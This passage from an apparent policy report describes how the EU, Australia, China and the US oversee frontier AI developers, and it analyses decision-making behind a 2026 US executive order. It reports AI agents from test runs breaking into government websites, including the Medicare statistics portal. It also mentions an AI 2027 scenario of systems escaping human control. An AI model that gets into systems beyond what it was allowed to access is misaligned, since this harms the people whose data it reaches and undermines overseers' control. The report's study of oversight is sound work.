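It is slightly unclear whether companies had to answer the requests. They were titled "Simple request for information", and in EU competition law a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. But Mondaq describes the AI Office's requests as legally binding and says that a developer of a general-purpose model can be fined for ignoring one.

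On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told the companies to "get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that he also mentioned the power to "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", and that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

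In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the EU AI Office's information requests. The office had found that the documents they voluntarily disclosed were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

All the leading companies answered, but on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

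Virkkunen explained that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the reports hadn't given her an overall picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. An information request can make a company write down what it knows. Getting it to search its records is harder, although a question such as "how many?" does push it to look.

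As far as public reports show, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or a fine by early December. A first case would be legally risky. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, since the models involved may not have been on the EU market yet. Virkkunen argues that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If the Commission lost on this point, companies would know that their internal models were out of its reach.

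Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting deadlines, applies only to the most advanced ones. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went beyond the Act.

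Companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but they must still obey the Act. Meta has to show the AI Office that it manages the same risks, and has to work out for itself how to prove it. The code is a firmer arrangement than the Accord or the British memoranda because a signatory that dropped it would still be bound by the Act.

### Australia

Australia uses frontier models but has no company that makes them. When an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, the evidence of what it had done was in OpenAI's records in the United States.

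A joint committee of the Australian parliament held a public hearing in Sydney on 6 October, less than two weeks after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach. An Australian committee can summon people in the country but has no practical way to force a witness to come from California. Altman declined to appear, and OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also sent representatives.

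The 12 members learned more from Kwon than officials had learned from OpenAI's first email. He said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for a technical contact, so the warning went to an inbox for tip-offs. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't written, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents and confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites.

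Kwon also said that OpenAI was checking agent tests back to November 2025 for further cases. A week earlier, the company had said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review, using about 7,000 dedicated chips to go through 50 petabytes of data. That is roughly $3 per chip per hour, close to an ordinary rental price, so the figure is at least plausible. The committee had no way to check whether the search was thorough.

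Kwon said OpenAI would now notify victims even before it understood what had happened. It had already done so with the New South Wales government, which it told about another hack within 48 hours, compared with 12 weeks for the Medicare notice. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that Kwon credited real-time monitoring, which sets off an alarm when a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't.

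OpenAI had commercial reasons to be helpful. Australia has refused to exempt AI companies from copyright law when they train models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic would like looser rules. Public opinion was another reason, since 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity in an August survey by JWS Research. A hostile hearing could have harmed the company more through later legislation than through bad publicity.

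Criminal law had much less effect. The Australian Federal Police told the committee that it hadn't begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A crime would also be hard to prove, since hacking offences usually require a person who intended to gain access without permission.

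On 10 November Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes a plan for a regulator that could evaluate models independently and impose significant penalties, with a bill to follow in 2027. The government is also considering an offence of failing to prevent harm. According to UA.News, a developer could be guilty if its model took harmful actions and it hadn't taken reasonable steps to stop them. Prosecutors wouldn't need to show that anyone at the company intended the harm.

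The written recommendations are weaker than the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a set time. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no new duty and set no start date. The government did not release the review's findings, so Australians can't compare the recommendations with what went wrong.

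Australia has about 27 million people, compared with some 450 million in the EU, so a company could afford to leave its market if complying with the rules became too expensive. A duty to report serious incidents probably wouldn't drive companies out, because OpenAI and Anthropic already have to report them in Europe and California, and both told parliament that they would welcome an Australian law. Australia would need more leverage to get access to unreleased models.

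Australia is drawing on expertise from abroad. It signed its own non-binding memorandum with Anthropic in April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026), and in May it agreed to share knowledge about capabilities and testing with Britain. Australia was still setting up its AI Safety Institute at the time, according to the government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

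### China

The Chinese government writes the rules for the country's AI companies, licenses their services, influences which chips they can buy and can stop their staff from leaving the country. Some of this is in published law, some comes from press reports with unnamed sources, and some is inferred by foreign officials.

China's published rules, which date from August 2023, require companies to assess the security of a generative AI service and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the Chinese public. The requirement covers services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The regulator had accepted filings for 346 services by the end of March 2025.

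A technical standard from 2024 describes the tests a company has to run. The company needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer. It draws at least 300 of them at random, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those. A second bank contains questions the model should answer, and the model may refuse at most 5% of those, so a developer can't pass by making a model that refuses everything sensitive.

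The standard's first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. The standard also covers discrimination, commercial violations and privacy. Filing therefore gives officials considerable control over what a chatbot says, but much less information about whether the model behind it could break into a network. The 2023 rules also exempt research and internal use that doesn't reach the public. An agent that escaped from a Chinese company's test might fall into the same gap that lawyers see in the EU's Act.

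**Officials and founders.** Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. On 17 February he was in the audience when Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs. State media showed both meetings. The meetings show that China's leadership was paying attention to the company, though American chief executives also meet their president. Little is known about what Chinese officials ask of founders in private.

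The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because officials feared they might reveal secrets. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Neither restriction appears in a published rule, and it isn't clear how many people they affected.

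The Chinese government also discourages companies from buying American chips. In July 2025 the internet regulator publicly summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to explain alleged security risks in a chip designed for China. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying another Nvidia chip. Such instructions may help explain why none of the advanced chips that the US government had approved for Chinese buyers had shipped by May 2026.

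A senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services and would probably continue, but gave no public evidence that would let outsiders check this. Others cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so the government could demand a company's data or models. The law is good evidence that the government has this power, and a sensible reason for a foreign ministry to keep its files off a Chinese chatbot. It doesn't show that officials have used the power on a particular company.

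Chinese AI companies have their own aims. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng had founded, and the fund paid for its early work. In a 2024 interview, Liang said his problem was getting chips, not money. Zhipu and MiniMax, two other developers, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now have public shareholders to satisfy.

The state's aims and the companies' diverge most clearly over chips. Beijing wants companies to use Chinese chips to make the country less vulnerable to American export controls, while the companies want to train good models quickly. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips, but that the company went back to Nvidia's for training after persistent technical failures. Later that year the newspaper reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres,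 where they could use Nvidia chips legally.

These reports describe companies that comply where they must and otherwise look for ways to make their own decisions, but they don't show that a company could defy a direct order. A founder who lives in China, with staff whose passports the authorities can hold, has far fewer ways to refuse than Amodei had in his dispute with the Pentagon.

### The five governments compared

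| Government | Frontier companies at home | What it can ask for | What it can compel | What it has obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Most of the leading ones | Early access, tests and public pledges | Export licences, documents for the FTC, exclusion from Pentagon work | Tests before release, a limited release of GPT-5.6, Fable 5 offline in June 2026 |
| Britain | Google DeepMind, under American ownership | Priority access and joint research under non-binding memoranda | Compliance with general laws, but no access to models | Early tests of several leading models, including Mythos Preview, and stronger safeguards in GPT-5 |
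| European Union | Mistral, some way behind the leaders | Signatures on the code of practice | Information, evaluations, fines, and withdrawal of a model from the EU market | Incident reports and answers from all the leading companies, but an incomplete picture |
| Australia | None | Testimony from abroad and voluntary notices | Little so far; a bill is due in 2027 | An apology, details of the breaches, and notice of a later hack within 48 hours |
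| China | Several, months behind the American leaders | Attendance at meetings and use of Chinese chips | Filing before public release, content controls and, according to press reports, limits on travel and chip purchases | Hundreds of filed services, but only partial success in moving training to Chinese chips |

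## How officials make decisions about AI

Officials can have early access to a model, good test results and the legal power to act, and still make little use of what they know. This seems to have happened with the June directive against Anthropic. Political scientists have studied for decades why governments decide as they do, and their explanations lead to different expectations about how governments will make decisions about AI.

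### Four accounts of how governments decide

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the American political scientist Graham Allison explained the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 three times, each time with a different idea of what a government is. John Kingdon gave another account of how governments make decisions in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). To compare these accounts, suppose a company tells the US government that its new model can break into banks' computer systems.

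The simplest account treats the government as a single rational actor that has goals, compares its options and picks the best one. Journalists assume this when they write that Washington wants something. Such a government would check the company's claim, weigh the danger to banks against the drawbacks of delaying the model, and treat any other model with the same skills the same way.

Allison also described governments as collections of agencies that follow routines. Soviet crews in Cuba laid out their missile sites much as they did at home, with little camouflage, so American analysts recognised the sites from aerial photographs. The crews were following standard designs, which nobody trying to hide missiles would have chosen. If agencies work this way, they will respond to the warning about banks in whatever ways they already know. The Treasury will call bankers, and the Commerce Department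 will consider export licences. Services Australia handled OpenAI's email about Medicare this way, treating it as another bug report.

In Allison's bargaining account, officials with different jobs and interests push for different policies, and the result may be one that none of them wanted. The response to the warning depends on who hears about it, who can get the president on the phone and how soon. Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that this account makes presidents look weaker than they are, since a president chooses most of the people who bargain and can overrule them.

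Kingdon concluded from 247 interviews about health and transport policy in Washington that officials take up a subject when a recognised problem, an already developed proposal and a favourable political moment coincide. Advocates often have a proposal first and wait for a problem to attach it to. A warning about banks might therefore lead to no action for a year, or revive an old plan that only roughly fits the danger.

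### From Mythos Preview to the June order

The June 2026 order on early access to new models is a good test case because reporters followed the drafting closely, though much of what they found comes from unnamed sources.

The Trump administration spent its first year removing AI rules. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, met technology companies and trade groups to discuss such models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was also working on a plan for the Pentagon to test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them. One of its two unnamed sources said this work had begun before Mythos.

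In late April, White House officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for an order. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which relayed a New York Times report. Another option was a formal government review.

It is unclear how close the administration came to a compulsory system. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* says an early draft would have made the review mandatory, and Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order* says the order would originally have required companies to share their models. Neither article names a source for its claim. Mitchell (2026), in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, described several competing drafts in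 early May. Her unnamed sources said some officials wanted to make early review a condition of government contracts.

One senior official publicly argued for something like a licence. Kevin Hassett directs the National Economic Council, which coordinates the president's economic policy. On 6 May he said that companies should release such models only once "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then wrote on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

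By 20 May the officials had settled on a voluntary draft, under which companies could share a model up to 90 days before release. Some companies wanted 14 days, according to unnamed sources in *Trump could sign AI executive order as soon as Thursday* (Gold, 2026). *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review*, a Reuters report citing The Information, says the cyber director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller developer Reflection AI on 19 May. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives.

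Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. He said, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and that he didn't want to do anything that would get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

The account of how Trump reached that view relies on unnamed sources. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March but still attended briefings on the draft order, and he had indicated that he could accept it. On the night of 20 May he began to object that a voluntary system could become compulsory in practice and that a later administration could abuse it. He called Trump the next morning without telling White House staff, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, which drew on Politico and the Washington Post.

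The Washington Post also reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had helped to change Trump's mind. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Musk called this false and said he had spoken to the president only after the decision, and that Meta said the same about Zuckerberg. An account from one of the Washington Post's sources partly supports them. The source said Trump decided to postpone the order after talking to Sacks and other industry leaders, spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg that afternoon, and then told his staff that the order couldn't go ahead. If so, the two men may have reinforced Trump's decision rather than prompted it.

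Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the AI executive order, according to unnamed sources in WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Trump signed it in private on 2 June with a 30-day limit.

Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) calls the signed version considerably weaker than the original. It cites an Axios source who credited Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, with the shorter window, the voluntary framework and the clause against licensing. But the May draft was already voluntary and ruled out licensing, so the two men can't have won either point by stopping the signing. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the two texts nearly identical. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared the signed order with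 a leaked draft and found one notable difference, which was that the window had been cut from 90 days to 30.

### Who wanted what

Trump's advisers were split into three camps, led by Sacks, by Hegseth, and by Wiles and Bessent, according to a Politico report relayed by IAPP. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the agencies were also fighting over who would test the models.

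| Who | What they wanted | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hassett | Proof of safety before release | On the record |
| Hegseth | Tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos, in case foreign adversaries used them as weapons | Unnamed sources |
| Wiles and Bessent | A voluntary first look for the government | Unnamed sources |
| Sacks | No system that could turn into licensing | Unnamed sources for his objection in May; on the record in favour of the 30-day version |
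| Commerce Department | To keep leading model testing through CAISI | Press accounts of private talks |
| Intelligence agencies | A larger part in testing | Press accounts of private talks |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | The voluntary system | Press accounts, partly from unnamed sources |
| Some other companies | 14 days instead of 90 | Unnamed sources |
| Musk and Zuckerberg | Reportedly, no order | Unnamed sources; both sides dispute the account of their calls |

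### Which account fits best

The bargaining account best explains the cancellation and the final text. Officials from several agencies had negotiated for weeks when a man who no longer held the job stopped them with a phone call. The final figure was 30 days, which nobody is on record as having asked for. If officials started at 90 days and companies at 14, the result was about 79% of the way to the companies' position. That overstates the companies' victory, because after 21 May the alternative was no order at all. Compared with no order, Wiles and Bessent gained 30 days, a third of the time they had wanted.

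Another of Allison's claims, that officials take the side of their agency, fits the evidence less well. Hassett wanted something close to a licence, while officials on his council were among those who helped Musk and others get the order stopped, according to unnamed people cited by Semafor. These officials' beliefs about AI and regulation seem to have mattered at least as much as where they worked.

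Kingdon's account better explains why the order came in the spring of 2026. Mythos gave officials a problem they recognised, and the cyber office was already working on a plan. Other ideas had already appeared in Biden's order. According to Mitchell's sources, officials also worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks before the midterm elections.

Trump also faced pressure from his own supporters. More than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter that week asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, 79% favoured government tests and 87% wanted the government to be able to block a model that threatens national security. The institute campaigns for AI regulation and commissioned the questions, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Musk, Sacks and the large AI companies, who are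 important political donors, were on the other side.

Agency routine explains some details, such as the NSA's secret benchmark, since the NSA keeps most of its work secret. It doesn't explain why the Treasury got the vulnerability clearinghouse. CISA and NIST normally handle serious software flaws, and an industry source said in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) that the Treasury's expertise in this was unclear. CSIS suggests the choice reflected Bessent's own activity after Mythos and concern for banks. So the Treasury may have got the job because Bessent was its secretary.

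The government's treatment of different companies is hard to explain if it was a single rational actor. The White House blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more organisations but didn't scrutinise OpenAI's wider distribution of GPT-5.5 in the same way, though tests by OpenAI and UK AISI had found GPT-5.5 almost as capable. The rational-actor account is still useful, because Trump wanted to reduce the danger from hacking without slowing American companies, and a short voluntary review is a reasonable way to do that. One unnamed source told Axios that the delay was mainly because Trump "just hates regulation". If so, Krasner's objection applies, because Sacks was telling the president what he already thought. Still, Trump had been ready to attend the ceremony, and it took the call to stop it.

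The evidence is also biased. People who talk to reporters anonymously about a policy fight often took part in it, and reporters are more likely to write about a quarrel than about an agency that followed its procedures. The bargaining account would look strong in such reports even if it were only partly true. The public facts that best support it are Hassett's remark, Wiles's reply, the sudden cancellation and the change from 90 days to 30.

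Sacks wrote on X that the new limit was "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He added that officials had agreed to apply the order only to models with a real jump in cyber ability. His earlier fear of licensing in practice was better founded than it appears from the signed text. Before the end of June, officials were helping to decide which customers could use GPT-5.6, without needing the 90-day clause.

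### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force is a task force made up of many of the same people. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vance, Hegseth, Bessent and Wiles are members, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which carried a Wall Street Journal report. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, who was secretary of state under George W. Bush, take part from outside the government.

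Anthropic might reasonably worry about this list, since Michael signed the memo behind the company's designation as a supply-chain risk. The intelligence agencies gain most from the choice of chair. They had sought a greater role in evaluating models, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*, and their director now leads the whole government's work on the subject.

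When the task force began, the White House had not released detailed information about it, so most of what is known about its charter comes from the press. Officials cited by the Wall Street Journal said the task force would leave industry with the main role in managing AI's risks. It is to review how companies now report hacks and breaches, and recommend ways for the government to respond better "under existing authorities". Read strictly, that phrase would limit the recommendations to powers the government already has, but the task force is also to consider a legal duty to report incidents, which might need a new law.

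The task force's report must cover finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services, the water supply and biological threats, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. The report is due after 120 days, or about 1 February 2027, and will go to Trump and Wiles. The task force can then continue or hand its work to an agency.

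At its first meeting, in mid-October, the task force adopted the charter and gave the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology three areas of risk to examine, as RedState (2026) reported:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses
- control of models and accountability for them

The council's members have a large stake in the answers they will give. Sacks is its co-chair, and Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, are members. They understand the industry well, but any answer they give about who is accountable for a model will partly concern themselves.

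Clayton's public remarks suggest what position the task force may take. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", because falling behind would increase the danger from adversaries. He also expected the government and companies to develop ways of managing risk through dialogue, as in other industries.

Trump has been blunter, calling warnings about AI a "hoax" and promising not to stifle the industry. In July 2025 he compared AI to a baby that had to thrive without "foolish rules". The task force can still be useful, since he has also signed the June order and the Accord, and officials can do a lot under a president who isn't paying attention to the details. But they can't easily recommend something he has ruled out in public. An official who takes the warnings seriously has good reason to present them as a matter of cyber defence or competition with China.

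The Trump administration circulated a draft executive order for an organisation in which frontier AI companies would regulate themselves, but the plan stalled, according to two people who saw a draft and spoke to The Information (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*).

### What officials believe and know

Officials who make decisions about AI hold different views of it. Bessent warned bankers about Mythos and helped revive the June order, but he dismissed AI leaders' warnings of existential risk as alarmist and unhelpful, according to Bloomberg's *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. He wanted the companies to police themselves. These positions are consistent if he thinks hacking is a real danger and human extinction isn't.

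Vance's views are harder to classify. He told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Three months later, he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves and escape human control. Asked whether the government could pause development if AI seemed to be getting out of hand, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

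Ben Buchanan, formerly Biden's AI adviser, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that extraordinarily capable AI would probably arrive within a few years, most likely while Trump was president. When Klein pressed him on how the government should prepare for job losses, Buchanan offered few specific policies. The Biden administration had done more on chips and security, where the White House already had staff, which is roughly consistent with Allison's account of routines.

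The interview appeared under the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) In a forum discussion of the interview, one commenter objected that a government is too large and incoherent to know anything so complicated, though some people and teams inside it do. Others thought a government that really knew would have acted far more decisively. The first objection seems better. Buchanan knew, but he took that knowledge with him when he left the White House in January 2025, and the new administration had deliberately broken with the old one's work.

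Surveys cover lower-ranking officials better than senior ones. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Many felt poorly informed and unprepared to make decisions about AI. A majority supported government oversight, and support among Republicans rose to a majority between the two surveys.

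In Britain, Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against developing superintelligent AI, briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. She estimated that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot. She was judging people she hoped to persuade, and those who agreed to meet her were probably more interested in AI than average, so parliamentarians as a whole may have known even less.

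All this evidence predates Mythos, and none of it measures what cabinet members understand. Crisis exercises, in which officials rehearse decisions, give some idea of how they would behave. Outsiders mostly have to rely on speeches and leaks to understand the decisions of 2026.

### How companies influence officials

A company can try to influence an official by paying lobbyists, hiring the official's former colleagues or drawing on expertise the official lacks. Critics worry that these methods lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, even without bribery. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is especially likely in AI because the technology changes quickly, the companies know more than the regulators and a few firms have most of the resources.

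Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies try to capture it in the United States. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. These were the channels they mentioned most often:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
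|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Status: officials defer to people they admire | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The numbers show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much influence it has, and seventeen people chosen for their expertise can't represent the whole field. But agenda-setting is plausibly the most influential channel, and later events fit that view. The first draft of an agreement shapes what others debate, and Zuckerberg pitched the idea of the Accord to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it, according to reports collected by Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

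Lobbying is the easiest channel of influence to measure. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, almost seven times as much as in 2023. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million. Meta spent about $26 million that year, more than two and a half times the yearly budget of the centre that tests frontier models for the US government, though Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

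These totals don't include phone calls from a chief executive to the president, which may matter more. They also don't measure results. The best evidence on results comes from ordinary regulation, where an agency has to publish a draft rule and invite comments. Yackee and Yackee (2006), cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), compared drafts and final versions of 40 federal rules and found that agencies tended to move towards what business commenters wanted. Nobody can make the same comparison for the June order, because an executive order needs no public comments and officials showed the draft to companies in private.

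People move between government and the AI industry. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, went to Anthropic in 2025, and so did Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at Biden's National Security Council. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Kupor came to the government from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned executives from Meta and OpenAI as lieutenant colonels to advise it on technology.

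An official who expects to work for a company later may treat it leniently, but if the government banned such moves, it would lose much of its expertise.

Officials' dependence on the companies' knowledge is the hardest influence to remove. Officials who know they don't understand a model will ask the people who built it, and *Law Proofing the Future* points out that those people have their own interests. But the alternative is usually to decide without asking, and the officials behind the June directive might have avoided some trouble if they had talked to more technical people, including some at Anthropic. Wei and colleagues recommend that governments and civil society build their own expertise, which would let officials keep listening to companies and check what they are told.

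Companies also often disagree with one another, which gives officials a way to test their claims. In May, OpenAI and Anthropic backed the order that Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly opposed. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who want light regulation, while Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports stricter rules.

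*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. It predicts that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many other groups, including doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies whose work AI threatens. Such opposing pressures might make the regulator hard for any one company to capture.

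Both sides of the debate accuse their opponents of regulatory capture. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would hurt its smaller rivals, while most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that capture would lead to too little regulation. Capture can have either result, but the June order is better evidence for the experts' fear, because the administration rejected a licensing requirement, which would have best protected large companies against small ones.

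Disagreement between companies protects the public only if officials hear both sides and somebody weighs the evidence. In May, supporters of the order had made their case over several weeks of meetings, while Sacks made his in a phone call on the last morning. Companies also tend to agree when their interests align. Companies on both sides of the order could accept a shorter window, and nobody who wanted a longer one had similar access to the president.

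## What crisis exercises and scenarios show about governments under pressure

Crisis exercises offer evidence about officials that doesn't depend on leaks and speeches. Participants hear about an invented emergency, play the officials who would handle it, and decide what to advise the president or prime minister. RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, has run a long series of these exercises on AI.

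### How an exercise works

RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* recounts that RAND first used its "Day After" method to study nuclear proliferation and later adapted it to attacks on computer networks.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI version. A run lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who don't have to prepare. They usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet members who advise the president on security crises. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. Each player represents the interests of a department but doesn't have to imitate its actual head. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

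An expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public news. The players ask questions, argue about what the events mean, discuss options that their fictional staffs have prepared, and advise the president. Then the scenario jumps forward, perhaps by a week, and the news usually gets worse. At the end, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first advice.

After an exercise, RAND's analysts search the notes for the judgments the advice depended on, the capabilities the players wished they had, and the plans they thought someone should have written in advance.

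Rich Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in its first year or so, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours per run, that is an average of about 13 players. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

### What an exercise can and cannot show

Crisis exercises are a good way to find out what officials would want to know, because a player who has to advise the president in 40 minutes soon notices which fact she is missing. They are poor evidence of what a government would actually do, so Girven's description of the aim as "not prediction but preparedness" is sensible.

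One reason is the small number of runs. If only 47% of groups would make a particular request, all four groups in an exercise would still make it about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). With six groups, the equivalent figure is 61%. These figures hold only if the groups are a random sample of the people who might be in office, and RAND chose its players for their careers and knowledge.

The players also differ a lot between runs. Of the 50 people who played Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group had 11 players, all from government. Another had 12, of whom nine were junior analysts and only one had worked in government.

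The script also limits what the results can show. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, players can't find out who carried out a cyberattack because the designers withheld that information, so it isn't surprising that players in every run wanted a better way to identify attackers. The events of the second turn happen regardless of what players recommended in the first, so the exercise can't show whether their advice would have worked.

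### Two Moonshots

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report on six runs of a scenario about artificial general intelligence (AGI). RAND recruits policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders as players for the series. Six runs of the usual size would have involved 60 to 96 people.

In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. That is roughly six times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. In the second turn, a leading American AI company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it says represents AGI, and asks the US government for direct support.

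The players often wanted to help American companies move faster by investing capital and relaxing energy regulations. They also looked for ways to give the companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. RAND's summary describes the arguments but not how many groups would have given the company what it asked for.

Players disagreed most about what would happen if China developed AGI first. Some thought the first country to do so would gain a lasting advantage. They supported more aggressive measures, some of which could make a crisis with China more dangerous, and accepted that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures to carry them out. Others doubted that the advantage would last and saw less reason to take such risks.

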